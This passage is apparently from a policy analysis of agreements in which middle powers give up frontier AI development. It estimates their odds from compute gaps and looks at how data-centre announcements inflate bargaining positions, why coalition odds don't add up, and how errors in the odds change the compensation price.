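The length of the agreement also matters. A state that gives up frontier AI for two years loses little if it wasn't going to start before then. If it gives up frontier AI permanently, it also loses the option of starting later, when chips might be cheaper or its relations with Washington worse. That option can be valuable even to a state with no current programme, because the state would use it mainly when having its own model mattered most.

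To measure what a state gives up by joining the agreement, one also has to compare the agreement with a world in which the frontier keeps moving. If all the leaders stopped and the threshold stayed fixed, a middle power with a 51-fold gap could close it in a little over four years by growing its compute 2.5-fold a year. Its odds would look excellent only because the others had stopped, so they would overstate what it gave up by joining. Those odds still matter for enforcement, because they show how tempting it would be to break the agreement.

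### Announcements as a bargaining tactic

If other governments pay a state according to its odds, the state has a reason to make those odds look higher. The easiest way is to announce data centres. Suppose the same middle power announces a 5 GW campus for 2028 but has not yet ordered any chips. At the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200, the campus would hold about 6 million H100e. A negotiator who counted all of it would raise their estimate of the state's odds of coming within a year of the frontier from 5% to 20%.

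If the negotiator gave the campus a 10% chance of opening on time and being available to a national project, the odds would be only 7%. Steps that cost money, such as paid chip orders, working grid connections and signed contracts with experienced researchers, are better evidence than a press release. It also matters whether the state or a foreign tenant has the right to use the site.

Paying only for real construction could lead a state to start building just to increase its compensation. The other parties could limit this by basing payments on what the state had committed to before the talks began, but that would be harsh on a government with a genuine plan it hadn't yet funded. Some states may instead play down their chances, for instance to avoid inspections or export controls.

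### Why coalition odds don't add up

In a blueprint for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues write that mid-sized economies likely face "insurmountable barriers" to developing frontier AI independently, but argue that a group of them could succeed together. Adding the members' separate odds would not capture this possibility, because several probabilities near zero still add up to a number near zero.

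If four states each have a gap of 10 and a σ of ln 3, each has about a 2% chance of having enough compute, and the four chances add up to 7%. If they pool all their compute in one project, the gap falls to 2.5 and the chance rises to 20%. Pooling helps this much because the same number of chips raises the chance only slightly when a project is far below the threshold, but by a lot when it is close.

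If the members can use only half of their combined compute as one system, the gap is 5 and the chance of success is back to 7%. If any member's departure would end the project, and each has a 90% chance of staying, the chance that all four stay is only 66%. Even with perfect pooling, the chance of success would then fall from 20% to 13%. The members' risks are also linked, since a single American decision to withhold chips could stop all of them at once.

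Adding up the separate odds of four independent national projects approximates the chance that at least one succeeds only when those odds are small. For five states with a 25% chance each, the odds would add up to 125%.

This makes it hard to decide what one member gives up if it leaves the coalition in return for a deal with the United States. With three members left, the gap is 3.3 and the chance of having enough compute is 14%. The departure therefore lowers the coalition's chance by more than 6 percentage points, over three times the 2% chance the member has on its own. But if all four members demanded payment for the reduction each could cause by leaving, their claims would add up to 26 points, more than the 20 the whole coalition had, so a negotiator dealing with them one at a time could easily pay for the same chance twice.

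### How an error in the odds changes the price

Suppose a middle power is considering a project that would cost $30 billion and leave it with a compute gap of 10. The project has a 50% chance of success with enough compute and, for simplicity, none without it. Success in four years would be worth $1.2 trillion, or about $1 trillion today at a discount rate of 5% a year.

If σ is ln 3, the state's chance of success is 0.9% and the project's expected benefit is $9 billion. This is less than the project's cost, so the state wouldn't go ahead anyway and would lose nothing by agreeing not to. If σ is ln 6, the chance is 5% and the expected benefit is $50 billion, so the state would give up $20 billion after costs by agreeing. An offer of $10 billion in guaranteed access to American models would be a pure gain in the first case but would cover only half the loss in the second.
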